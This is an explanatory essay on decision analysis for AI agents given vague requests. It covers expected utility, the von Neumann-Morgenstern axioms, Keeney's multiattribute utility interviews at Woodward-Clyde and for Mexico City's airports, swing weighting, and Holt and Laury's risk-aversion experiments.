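# Turning vague requests to AI agents into measurable goals and risk profiles

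## What an agent must know before it can act on a vague request

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks for a person by reading files, running commands and changing settings, deciding what to do next as it goes. People give agents tasks in ordinary language and leave out a great deal. A user who types "secure my data" names a topic but doesn't say how to tell success from failure, which failure would be worst, or how much risk is acceptable. Decision analysis, the applied study of choice when outcomes are uncertain, offers methods for filling such gaps with numbers and supplies most of the vocabulary for the problem.

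"Secure my data" could mean at least three things: stop other people from reading the data, stop anything from destroying or corrupting it, or make sure the owner can always get at it. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004), a standard for US government computer systems, treats these as separate objectives, called confidentiality, integrity and availability. These objectives conflict. Copying everything to a cloud service makes permanent loss much less likely but gives thieves one more place to steal from. *Security Trade-offs of Cloud Backup*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014), quotes another writer making this point and endorses it. Encryption can improve confidentiality but reduce availability. With the optional setting described in Apple's *How to turn on Advanced Data Protection for iCloud*, most of a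 user's cloud data stays unreadable to outsiders even if attackers breach the servers. But Apple then has no keys to recover that data, so a user who forgets the passcode and has no working recovery method left is locked out of it too. The setting also switches off access through the iCloud website unless the user turns it back on.

To choose between such measures, an agent needs four inputs. The first is the user's objectives, or what the user wants the decision to achieve. The second is an attribute for each objective, which is a measurable quantity that stands for it, such as hours of work lost per year. The third is the probability of each outcome under each available action. The fourth is the utility of each outcome, a number for how good or bad it would be, together with the user's risk attitude, which is how much average gain the user would give up for certainty, or the reverse. A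 risk profile is the full numerical statement the agent acts on, and it consists of the outcomes that matter, their utilities, the risk attitude and any hard limits. It excludes probabilities because they describe the world rather than the user.

### Objectives and attributes

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) divides objectives into fundamental ones, which a person wants for their own sake in a given situation, and means objectives, which matter because they help achieve something else. Encrypting a disk, for example, is a means of keeping strangers from reading one's medical letters, which is closer to an end. The same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. One student wants knowledge in order to earn a higher salary, while another simply likes knowing things. An agent that mistakes a means such as encryption for an end will keep pursuing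 it after it has stopped helping.

An agent can ask users to list their objectives, but the list will probably be incomplete, and a three-word request presumably leaves out even more. Bond and colleagues asked 84 MBA students to write down every objective that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had all made recently. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of these they had already written down. In the 62 usable questionnaires, they ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided. Ticking an item takes little effort, so the count alone may overstate the problem. But the students also missed objectives they ranked highly. 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first.

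An objective is something a person wants, and an attribute measures how much of it the person got. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* says that a good attribute is unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable, and sorts attributes into natural, proxy and constructed ones. Hours of work lost is a natural attribute, because everyone interprets it the same way. The share of files with a backup less than a day old is a proxy, which an agent can compute easily but which measures the loss the user fears only indirectly. A constructed attribute is a scale built for the purpose, such as the one in the federal standard. Agencies use it to rate the harm from losing confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, as low (a limited adverse effect), moderate (a serious one) or high (a severe or catastrophic one). In NIST's examples, an organisation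 might rate its public information low for confidentiality and moderate for the other two, and its sensitive contract information moderate for confidentiality and integrity but low for availability. An agent asked to make both kinds of file "secure" would therefore need to do different work on each.

The standard advice is to identify fundamental objectives first and then find an attribute to measure each one. According to *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007), these objectives should define why the decision maker is interested in the decision at all. But human decision makers often receive a ready-made list of attributes, with no opportunity to consider what they fundamentally want, according to *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*. With software, it is also easy to start from attributes, because some, such as the number of missing updates or open network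 ports, are already at hand.

### The expected-utility rule

Decision theorists call an option a lottery when they describe it as a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Every action open to an agent is a lottery in this sense, including doing nothing. A utility function gives each outcome a number so that the option with the highest average number, weighted by probability, is the preferred one. In symbols, the expected utility of an action A is

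EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | A) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The rule is to take the action with the highest EU.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. It gives two sets of utilities, which could belong to two different walkers.

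| | First walker | Second walker |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of staying dry with no umbrella to carry | 10 | 8 |
| Utility of staying dry but carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Utility of getting wet | 0 | 2 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it at home | 4 | 4.4 |

For the first walker, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than the sure 5 from taking it. For the second, leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than the sure 4. Both walkers rank the three outcomes in the same order and face the same weather, yet the first should take the umbrella and the second should leave it. An agent therefore needs to know how much its user prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order. Grades such as low, moderate and high are not enough, because nobody can work out from them whether one high-impact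 leak is worse than ten moderate outages.

Readers of Schneier's post made much the same point without algebra. Schneier had concluded that for most people the risk of losing data is greater than the risk of theft. One commenter agreed that loss is more likely but disputed that it is more severe, since losing your copy of some credit card details is a nuisance, while having a thief copy them can be a disaster. Another observed that risk is probability times loss, so anyone who ranks two risks has already made a value judgement. Both were right, and an agent that sets up cloud backup for everybody has made that judgement for each user.

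### What the axioms guarantee

It is not obvious that anyone should rank options by their average utility. One defence is that over many independent repetitions of a gamble, the average utility per round will almost certainly come close to the expected utility. This defence works for a casino, but it is weaker for choices that people make once or twice, such as a career or a marriage, and for gambles that can't be repeated after a loss, such as risking a family's only photo archive.

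The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a defence in 1944 that does not rely on repetition. They started from a person's preferences between lotteries and laid down conditions, or axioms, for those preferences to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents four:

- Completeness: faced with any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
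- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some mixture of A and C, with the right probabilities, is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the person faces each of them with the same probability and the same third lottery otherwise.

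Transitivity has the most vivid argument behind it. A person who strictly prefers A to C, but would also swap A for B and B for C, will pay a little to swap C for A. A trader can repeat these trades until the person runs out of money. Independence is more contested, because people often violate it without seeming foolish.

Completeness, the requirement that a person can compare any two outcomes, is more demanding than it seems. Probably not everyone can compare teaching two more people to read with helping two more people live to sixty, and a computer user may never have considered how many leaked letters would be as bad as one lost photo album. Many theorists therefore do not think rationality requires completeness. They require only that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without contradiction. Some of the numbers an agent needs may therefore not exist until somebody asks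 the user for them.

The continuity axiom implies that a person would accept some tiny chance of death for ten dollars. Many people deny this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. A user might similarly insist that no benefit could justify any chance, however small, of losing the family photographs. No ordinary utility function represents that preference, and an agent that took it literally could do almost nothing to the computer that holds the photographs, since nearly every change carries some chance of losing them. A hard limit on actions, such as a ban on deleting anything in the photo folder, avoids this problem because it removes options without changing the utilities.

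Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet the four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the person does. The preferences determine this function except for its zero and unit. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales lead to the same choices because they differ only in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

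Because the zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary, one person's utilities can't be added to another's without further assumptions. This is a problem for an agent that manages a shared family drive. The four axioms require only that preferences be consistent. A person who wants a colleague's files destroyed can satisfy all of them, so an agent that serves a consistent user may still be serving a bad purpose.

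### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

A utility function contains an attitude to risk, as an example with money shows. If a person's utility for a sum x is √x, a 50-50 chance of 0 or 100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √100 = 5. A sure 25 has the same utility, √25 = 5, so the person values it as much as the lottery. That sure amount is the lottery's certainty equivalent. The lottery pays 50 on average, so this person would give up half the average payout to avoid the uncertainty.

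Economists call someone risk-averse if their certainty equivalent is below the average payoff. A square-root utility curve produces risk aversion because it is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, so the first 25 adds as much utility as the next 75. If the curve were a straight line, the certainty equivalent would equal the average payoff of 50 and the person would be risk-neutral. If the curve steepened as it rose, the certainty equivalent would be above 50.

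The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 argument that a rich man, but not a pauper, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The square-root curve gives the same pattern if x stands for everything a person owns. To someone who owns nothing else, the lottery ticket is worth a sure 5,000 ducats. To someone who also has a million ducats, it is worth about 9,975, almost the full average of 10,000. The same utility function can therefore produce great caution in one situation and very little in another, so the agent has to know the user's circumstances as well as the curve, such as whether a file it might delete is the only copy or one of five.

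Expected utility theory represents attitudes to risk only through the bend of this curve, and some theorists find that too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, lists four major challenges to it: risk aversion, infinite value, goods that resist comparison, and imprecise probabilities. It also calls expected utility the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends.

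### Why the utilities require elicitation

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a utility function from a person's preferences over every possible lottery. An agent that has only been told "secure my data" knows almost none of those preferences. If the user chooses consistently, the axioms guarantee that a suitable function exists, but they don't specify its values. Somebody has to obtain these through questions, choices or observation, a process called elicitation. Probabilities are easier in one respect, because an agent can look up how often disks fail and use the answer for many users, but it can't look up how much a particular person would mind a failure.

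In the holiday example, an agent could assign utility 1 to "nothing goes wrong" and utility 0 to "every file lost for good", then ask the user what chance of total loss would be exactly as bad as a stranger certainly reading the whole mailbox. Few people have an answer ready, but if the user says 30%, the leak has a utility of 0.7.

Answers of this kind are stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer. Revealed preferences are what their choices imply. Some economists hold that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, while most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe a ruling in which a US appeals court gave the two kinds of evidence equal standing in valuing damaged natural resources. The court also accepted that people can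 value a resource they never use. Such a value leaves little behaviour to observe, as does a user's dread of a leak that has not happened yet.

Behaviour can also mislead when there is plenty of it. A technician who commented on Schneier's post had given customers a single icon that backed up their files and then shut the computer down. Every time a disk failed or someone dropped a laptop, the backup was far out of date. An agent judging these customers by their clicks would probably conclude that they cared very little about their files, but they still asked the technician to recover them.

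## A company's goals turned into a utility function, 1975

The most direct way to obtain someone's utilities is to interview them. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) gives an unusually full account of such an interview. Ralph Keeney was advising Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering consultancies that worked on dams, nuclear power plants and pipelines and earned about $25 million in fees in 1973. In its statement of purpose, the company promised employees an environment in which they could realise their "personal, professional, and financial goals". This is as vague as the request "secure my data". A manager can't tell from it whether to spend a surplus on salaries, training or reserves.

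Keeney turned this purpose into a multiattribute utility function, a rule that assigns a single utility to an outcome described by several attributes. He did this with several executives but reports the details for one, Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firms and a member of the group's long-range planning committee. Nair also worked with Keeney on the method, so he was better informed and probably more patient than most people who make requests of an AI agent.

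### From a statement of purpose to ten attributes

The planning committee had made a first attempt in 1972. It drew an objectives hierarchy, a tree with the overall objective at the top, more specific objectives below it and an attribute at the end of each branch. The committee divided the company's purpose into financial growth and growth in professional capabilities, gave each a weight of 0.5, and kept dividing until it had twelve attributes. Each attribute's final weight was the product of the weights along its branch. Staff proficiency had a weight of 0.5 within professional growth, and formal training had a weight of 0.3 within proficiency, so formal training's final weight was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. Retained earnings, the profit a company keeps instead of paying out, had a final weight of 0.12.

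For each attribute, the committee multiplied the weight by the gap between the present and desired states to see where the company most needed to improve. The directors thought this was much better than talking about goals informally, but Keeney found four faults in the method. The committee had set the weights without explicitly considering how much each attribute could vary, and it had estimated the value of different levels by direct rating, one attribute at a time. Its formula could rank sure outcomes but not lotteries. And because the formula added up the scores, it couldn't show where two objectives overlapped.

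For each attribute, Keeney and Nair first asked whether they could find a better one. The committee had measured foreign business by counting the places abroad that the company covered adequately. But the company was expanding overseas mainly to soften the effect of an American recession, so the committee switched to foreign fees as a percentage of American fees, which measured that protection more directly and was easier to calculate.

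The attribute for formal training was the average number of degrees per professional, counting a bachelor's degree as one, a master's as two and a doctorate as three. In 1972 the committee had named 2.25 as the ideal. Keeney and Nair worked out that if a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need a doctorate to reach that average, so Nair lowered the ideal to 2.1. They had also planned to use a range of 1 to 3, but narrowed it to 1.5 to 2.5 after realising that a company near 1 or 3 would look nothing like Woodward-Clyde.

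The final list had ten attributes. Four were financial: retained earnings (0 to 8% of fees), annual growth of the retirement fund (0 to 30%), annual rises in base pay (0 to 30%), and incentive pay (0 to 8% of fees). The other six were professional: coverage of the United States, business abroad, the range of disciplines the company could offer, spending on relevant experience, formal training, and other professional development.

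### Testing whether the attributes can be separated

Ten attributes with only three levels each make 59,049 possible outcomes, too many for anyone to rate. An analyst can instead assess each attribute separately and combine the results, but only if the person's preferences meet certain independence conditions.

Two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if the rate at which a person would trade one for the other doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. Nair's preferences failed this test when he and Keeney tried to split base pay into three attributes: pay for senior principals, pay for junior principals and associates, and pay for associate candidates. He would give up more retained earnings to raise the candidates' pay if the other groups got large rises, because fairness then required something comparable for the candidates. Keeney and Nair therefore kept a single attribute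 for base pay and left the committee members to consider fairness when they judged it.

The same tests exposed some duplication. The committee dropped "ability to attract shareholder investment", because retained earnings and pay already covered it, and merged two retirement attributes into one. Base pay and incentive pay also overlapped slightly in purpose, so the condition did not hold exactly for them. After much checking, Keeney and Nair accepted it as a reasonable approximation.

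Utility independence concerns risk. An attribute is utility independent of the others if a person's preferences between lotteries on it don't depend on the levels of the others. Nair was indifferent between retained earnings of 2% for certain and a 50-50 chance of 0 or 8%. If retained earnings are utility independent, he should be indifferent between these two options whether the retirement fund is growing by 30% a year or not at all. Keeney confirmed that the condition held for retained earnings and, as a check, for some other attributes.

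### When utilities add and when they multiply

These conditions restrict the formula to two possible forms. The derivation is short for two attributes. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of the separate attributes, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. Let u be the utility of the whole outcome, which is 0 when both attributes are at their worst and 1 when both are at their best. The scaling constant k₁ is the utility of having the first attribute at its best and the second at its worst, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse case.

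Suppose each attribute is utility independent of the other. Changing the second attribute then leaves the person's preferences between lotteries on the first unchanged. Since preferences fix a utility function except for its zero and unit, the change can only shift or stretch the first attribute's curve:

u = a + b·u₁

Here a and b may depend on the second attribute. With the first attribute at its worst, u₁ is 0, so a is the utility of the second attribute alone, which is k₂·u₂. With the first at its best, u is a + b, and by the same argument it rises in a straight line from k₁ to 1 as u₂ goes from 0 to 1. So a + b = k₁ + (1 − k₁)·u₂. Subtracting a gives b, and putting both into the first equation gives

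u = k₁·u₁ + k₂·u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·u₁·u₂

If k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, the last term disappears and the function is additive: the utility of the whole is a weighted sum of the utilities of the parts. If they don't, define a number K by K·k₁·k₂ = 1 − k₁ − k₂. The equation then becomes

1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁·u₁) × (1 + K·k₂·u₂)

This is the multiplicative form. For three or more attributes, Keeney uses a theorem that allows only the same two forms, with one factor in the product for each attribute. The theorem requires one attribute to be utility independent of all the others, and each pair that includes this attribute to be preferentially independent of the rest. Setting every attribute to its best level gives an equation for K:

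1 + K = (1 + K·k₁) × (1 + K·k₂) × … × (1 + K·kₙ)

Constants that sum to more than 1 make K negative (but above −1), and constants that sum to less than 1 make it positive.

If k₁ = 0.6 and k₂ = 0.5, they sum to 1.1, so K × 0.3 = −0.1 and K = −1/3. Raising the second attribute from worst to best then adds 0.5 if the first is at its worst, but only 0.4 if the first is at its best. A negative K therefore means the attributes are substitutes, like two backups of the same photo album. If k₁ = 0.3 and k₂ = 0.2, K is about 8.3, and raising the second attribute adds 0.2 if the first is at its worst but 0.7 if the first is at its best. These attributes are complements, like an encrypted file and its password.

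The sign of K also determines which of two lotteries a person prefers. The first gives an even chance of both attributes at their best or both at their worst. The second uses a coin flip to decide which attribute is at its best and which is at its worst. With constants of 0.6 and 0.5, the first lottery is worth 0.5 and the second is worth (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. A person prefers the second lottery if K is negative, prefers the first if K is positive, and is indifferent if the utilities simply add.

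### Nair's answers

Keeney found Nair's utility curve for retained earnings by asking Nair for certainty equivalents. He set the utility of 0% at 0 and of 8% at 1, and each answer gave another point on the curve.

| 50-50 lottery over retained earnings | Nair's certainty equivalent | Utility of that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 8% | 2% | 0.5 |
| 0% or 2% | 0.75% | 0.25 |
| 2% or 8% | 4% | 0.75 |
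| 4% or 8% | 5.5% | 0.875 |

Each utility in the last column is the average of the utilities of the two prizes. Nair was risk-averse, since he valued a lottery that averaged 4% at only 2%. As a check, Keeney had him compare a sure 4% with a lottery giving a 0.75 chance of 8% and a 0.25 chance of nothing. Nair found them equally good, which again gives 4% a utility of 0.75.

The utility curve for formal training, measured in degrees per professional, rises and then falls. Nair gave 2.1 a utility of 1, and gave 1.5 and 2.5 a utility of 0 because he judged them about equally bad. He valued 1.7 as much as a 50-50 chance of 1.5 or 2.1, so its utility is 0.5. The utility of 1.8 was 0.75, and he thought 2.3 was exactly as good.

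To find the scaling constants, Keeney first had Nair imagine every attribute at its worst level and choose the one he would most like to raise to its best. Nair chose retained earnings, then formal training, and went on until he had ranked all ten. Keeney then turned the ranking into numbers by asking trade-off questions about nine pairs of attributes. In one, he described an option with retained earnings at their lowest and the retirement fund growing by 30%, and asked "how high would retained earnings have to be" for Nair to be just as happy with no growth in the fund. Nair answered 3%. On his curve for retained earnings, 3% has a utility of 0.66, so the constant for the retirement fund had to be 0.66 times the constant for retained earnings.

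The answers to these questions give only the ratios between the constants. To find their actual sizes, Keeney asked Nair to compare a sure outcome with a lottery. The sure outcome had retained earnings at 8% and the nine other attributes at their worst. The lottery gave all ten attributes at their best with some probability, and otherwise all ten at their worst. Nair settled by trial and error on 0.67 as the probability that made the two equally good. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0 = 0.67, so k₁ is 0.67 and the constant for the retirement fund is about 0.44.

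The ten constants added up to 4.505, far above 1, so Nair's function was multiplicative. An additive function would have required an answer of about 0.15 to the last question. With that total, K must lie between −1 and −0.99, whatever the individual constants. Growth in the retirement fund from its worst to its best level therefore adds 0.44 to utility when everything else is at its worst, but only about 0.15 when retained earnings are at their best. Keeney calls this "complementarity", though economists would normally call the attributes substitutes. He attributes it to the committee's feeling that a company with high retained earnings can "take care of" its other needs.

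This depends on the length of time. A company can make up for one bad year in the next, but waiting five years to put savings into neglected areas is much less attractive. Nair's answer to the last question was 0.75 when the attributes stood for a single year and 0.67 when they were averages over three years. An agent leaves out the same information when it asks how bad an outage would be without saying how long it lasts.

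Keeney checked how much depended on the 0.67 by recalculating the function with other values and showing Nair what each implied. For example, consider a sure outcome with every attribute at a utility of 0.5, which includes retained earnings of only 2% and 1.7 degrees per professional. At 0.67, this outcome is at least as good as a gamble with a 92% chance of the best level on every attribute and an 8% chance of the worst level on every attribute. Nair kept his answer after seeing the results.

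It is still the least reliable number in the analysis, and all ten constants are proportional to it. Keeney and Sicherman (1975) concede in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives* that people find it very difficult to judge attributes at their extreme levels, and even harder to answer a question that changes all of them at once. People give unreliable answers even to much simpler lottery questions.

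A stronger check would test whether the function predicts choices that were not used to build it. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes such a test by Yntema and Klem with twenty US Air Force pilots. They assessed each pilot's utility function for the safety of landing under different cloud ceilings, visibilities and amounts of remaining fuel. Each pilot then chose the better situation in each of forty pairs, and Yntema and Klem found that the functions matched these choices satisfactorily. Keeney reports no such test for Nair.

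The same survey describes a less expert subject, a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance running short against letting blood go out of date. She had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, but Keeney's interview to assess her preferences went smoothly. He came to suspect that willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education. People often hand a task to an agent to avoid thinking hard about it, so that willingness may be rarer than quantitative training.

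### What the company did with the function

Nair repeated the procedure with the other members of the 1974 planning committee. Their answers led to small changes in his function, which then served as the company's consensus function. It was meant to help the executives explain their priorities to each other and find out where they disagreed, and Keeney says the board would not follow it blindly. One participant said he had made such trade-offs all his life, but that the process had been "somewhat fuzzy" until then.

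An analyst could also use the function to calculate the best division of a fixed sum among salaries, reserves, training and other uses, because several attributes were shares of the company's fees. Late in 1974 the company merged its subsidiaries into a single firm with five regional divisions. Many directors judged the plan by whether it would improve performance on the listed attributes. They judged this subjectively, so the list contributed to the decision even where nobody calculated a utility.

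Woodward-Clyde then funded a group to bring decision analysis into its own consulting, which suggests that its managers found the exercise useful. But this is a consultant's account of satisfied clients, and Keeney offers no evidence that the exercise improved the company's decisions.

### Mexico City adds the probabilities

Woodward-Clyde had no particular decision to make, so nobody needed probabilities. Mexico's Ministry of Public Works did need them in 1971, when it had to recommend how to develop the capital's airports for the rest of the century. Its consultants, Keeney, Howard Raiffa and Richard de Neufville, spent 50 man-days on the work, according to *Airport Development for Mexico City* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993).

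*A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) lists six attributes: cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and access time. Most had concrete units. The analysts measured social disruption by the number of people the building work would displace, and safety by the number of people killed or seriously injured per aircraft accident. Capacity, in flights per hour, needed separate figures for 1975, 1985 and 1995, so the analysts combined the three in a small utility function inside the larger one.

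The director of airports supplied the preferences. For every strategy, the analysts assessed a probability distribution over each attribute. They assumed that the attributes varied independently to keep the calculations manageable. This assumption is separate from the independence conditions on preferences. Noise and displacement might well rise together if a new runway went ahead, even if the director's preferences about each were independent.

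The consultants recommended improving the existing airport before committing irrevocably to a new one at Zumpango, north of the city. By then, a second model had added political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course later. According to Keeney, the work had a major impact on the ministry's recommendations to the president, but its effect on the final decision is unclear. He also calls quantifying preferences the weakest part of decision analysis, because simulation models could already supply many of the probabilities.

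### An early attempt to automate the interview

Fifty man-days is too much for most decisions, and even Nair's interview involved a lot of tedious arithmetic. Keeney and Sicherman wrote an interactive program called MUFCAP to do part of the work. The user typed in the attributes and their ranges, described a curve for each, and entered pairs of outcomes that seemed equally good. The program calculated the constants and K, then drew curves through other outcomes that should be equally good if the user's answers were right, so that the user could object if they didn't seem so.

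It also removed the need for the hardest question, in which someone has to weigh a lottery over all the attributes at once. Once the ratios between the constants are known, their absolute size can be calculated from one more pair of equally good outcomes that differ in only two attributes. The program could then rank uncertain options by expected utility and show how the ranking changed with different constants or with different people's stored preferences.

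The user still had to supply the objectives and attributes, and the program had no routine for testing the independence conditions, which the paper left as a future improvement. The paper describes how the program could have handled the Mexico City study, but reports no trial with real decision makers.

The program started with default preferences so that users could get results straight away. It used an additive function with equal scaling constants and a straight-line curve for every attribute. A user who never changed these defaults would get a precise ranking of options based on risk-neutral preferences that nobody had expressed.

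### Why a weight means nothing without a range

A scaling constant measures the value of moving one attribute from the bottom of its range to the top, so it changes when the range changes. People tend to misread it as a measure of the attribute's importance. Nair's constant for the retirement fund was 0.66 times his constant for retained earnings, which ranged from 0 to 8% of fees. With the same preferences, the ratio would have been 0.66/0.75 = 0.88 if that range had stopped at 4%. If it had stopped at 2%, the ratio would have been 1.32, and the retirement fund would have had the larger constant.

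The first fault Keeney found in the 1972 exercise was that people gave weights without thinking about the range of levels each attribute could take. The committee gave formal training a weight of 0.075, below half of the other attributes. Two years later, when Nair considered a specific improvement in formal training from the worst level to the best, he ranked it second only to retained earnings. The comparison is imperfect because the committee set the weight while Nair alone made the later ranking, and the ideal level had changed in between. Still, the committee's weights were a poor guide to how Nair would rank the attributes when he had definite levels to compare.

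The usual remedy is swing weighting, and Nair's ranking is its first step. The analyst describes an outcome with every attribute at its worst level and asks which attribute the person would most like to raise to its best level. That swing gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings against it. Nair's swing in retained earnings from 0 to 8% would get 100, and the swing in the retirement fund from 0 to 30% would get 66. For an additive function, dividing each score by the total gives the constants. For a multiplicative function, the scores give only the ratios between the constants, so the analyst must ask one more question to fix their absolute size. An agent that asks a user to rate the importance of privacy from 1 to 10 learns far less, because the user doesn't know which improvement in privacy to rate.

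Weights can also depend on how finely the user divides the objectives. With MUFCAP's default of equal constants, base pay gets 10% of the total weight if it is one of ten attributes. If the user replaces it with separate base-pay attributes for three groups of staff, there are twelve attributes, and base pay gets 3/12, or 25%, even though nobody cares more about pay than before. A person who spreads points fairly evenly over any list of attributes will produce the same distortion.

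Swing weighting helps only if the person thinks about the size of each swing. The analyst can check this by asking how much the person values raising all three kinds of pay together. In an additive function, the three separate constants should add up to that value. Keeney and Sicherman's program also let the user group the three kinds of pay under a single attribute, as the Mexico City analysts had done with capacity. The weight of pay as a whole then stays the same however many parts it has.

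## Measuring the same person's preferences in different ways

Keeney measured Nair's attitude to risk mainly with one kind of question, the certainty equivalent. When researchers test the same people with several methods, a person who looks cautious on one often looks reckless on another. This contradicts what economists call procedural invariance, the assumption in standard decision theory that all sound methods give the same answer because they measure the same preferences. If the assumption held, an agent could use whichever method was quickest.

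### Ten choices between two lotteries

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave students and business school staff a list of ten choices, which is now one of the most widely used methods of measuring risk aversion. Option A always pays $2.00 or $1.60 and option B always pays $3.85 or $0.10, so only the probabilities change from one choice to the next.

| Row | Option A | Option B | A's average payoff minus B's | Risk coefficient at which A and B are equally good |
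|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% $2.00, 90% $1.60 | 10% $3.85, 90% $0.10 | $1.17 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% $2.00, 80% $1.60 | 20% $3.85, 80% $0.10 | $0.83 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% $2.00, 70% $1.60 | 30% $3.85, 70% $0.10 | $0.50 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% $2.00, 60% $1.60 | 40% $3.85, 60% $0.10 | $0.16 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% $2.00, 50% $1.60 | 50% $3.85, 50% $0.10 | −$0.18 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% $2.00, 40% $1.60 | 60% $3.85, 40% $0.10 | −$0.51 | 0.41 |
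| 7 | 70% $2.00, 30% $1.60 | 70% $3.85, 30% $0.10 | −$0.85 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% $2.00, 20% $1.60 | 80% $3.85, 20% $0.10 | −$1.18 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% $2.00, 10% $1.60 | 90% $3.85, 10% $0.10 | −$1.52 | 1.37 |
| 10 | $2.00 for certain | $3.85 for certain | −$1.85 | none |

A risk-neutral person chooses A in the first four rows, where it pays more on average, and B from row 5 on. A risk-averse person keeps choosing A for more rows. Even the most cautious person should choose B in row 10, where B is certain to pay more.

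The last column comes from a family of utility functions with a single parameter:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It is 0 for a risk-neutral person, positive for a risk-averse person and negative for a risk-seeking one. (The formula does not work at r = 1, where the logarithm replaces it.) The square-root curve used earlier for Bernoulli's lottery corresponds to r = 0.5. In row 6, a person with that curve compares 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.35 for A with 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 = 1.30 for B, and chooses A. In row 7 the figures are 1.37 for A and 1.47 for B, so the person switches to B.

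Anyone whose r lies between 0.41 and 0.68 also switches in row 7. The list therefore gives an interval for each person's r, and people within the same interval can value a gamble very differently. A person with r = 0.41 would value a 50-50 chance of $100 or nothing at a sure $31, while a person with r = 0.68 would value it at a sure $11. An agent that recorded only the midpoint would greatly overstate how precisely the ten answers measure r.

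### Real money and larger stakes

Holt and Laury paid people for one of the ten rows, chosen at random. They then repeated the list with all prizes 20, 50 or 90 times larger, sometimes for real cash and sometimes hypothetically. Most participants behaved as the method requires, and only 28 of 212 ever switched back from B to A on their first list. About two-thirds made more than four safe choices, even though no prize on that list was above $4.

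| Size of prizes | Average number of safe choices, hypothetical | Average number of safe choices, real cash |
|---|---|---|
| As in the list | not asked | 5.2 |
| 20 times larger | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times larger | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times larger | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became more cautious as the stakes rose when the money was real, but raising imaginary stakes had almost no effect. Of the 93 people who answered both versions at 20 times the original stakes, 44 were more cautious with real cash, 7 were less cautious and 42 didn't change. At 90 times the original stakes, option A paid at least $144, while option B could pay as little as $9. Six of the 18 people who faced this list switched to B only in row 10, where there was no chance of getting the $9. The two treatments with the highest stakes had only 19 and 18 participants, so their averages are rough, but the direction of the effect is clear.

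In the original sessions, most people saw the lists in the same order, with small prizes first, then large hypothetical prizes, then large real ones. Practice or fatigue could have caused part of the change. Holt and Laury (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects*, ran new sessions without this problem and still found that larger stakes increased caution when the money was real.

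These results also count against using a single coefficient. Multiplying every prize by 20 multiplies the expected utility of both options by 20^(1−r), so a person with a fixed r should switch in the same row at any stakes. An exponential utility curve fails in the opposite direction. Fitted to the small prizes, it predicts nine safe choices at 20 times the stakes, where people actually made six. Holt and Laury got a good fit with a curve that combines the two:

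U(x) = (1 − exp(−a·x^(1−r))) / a

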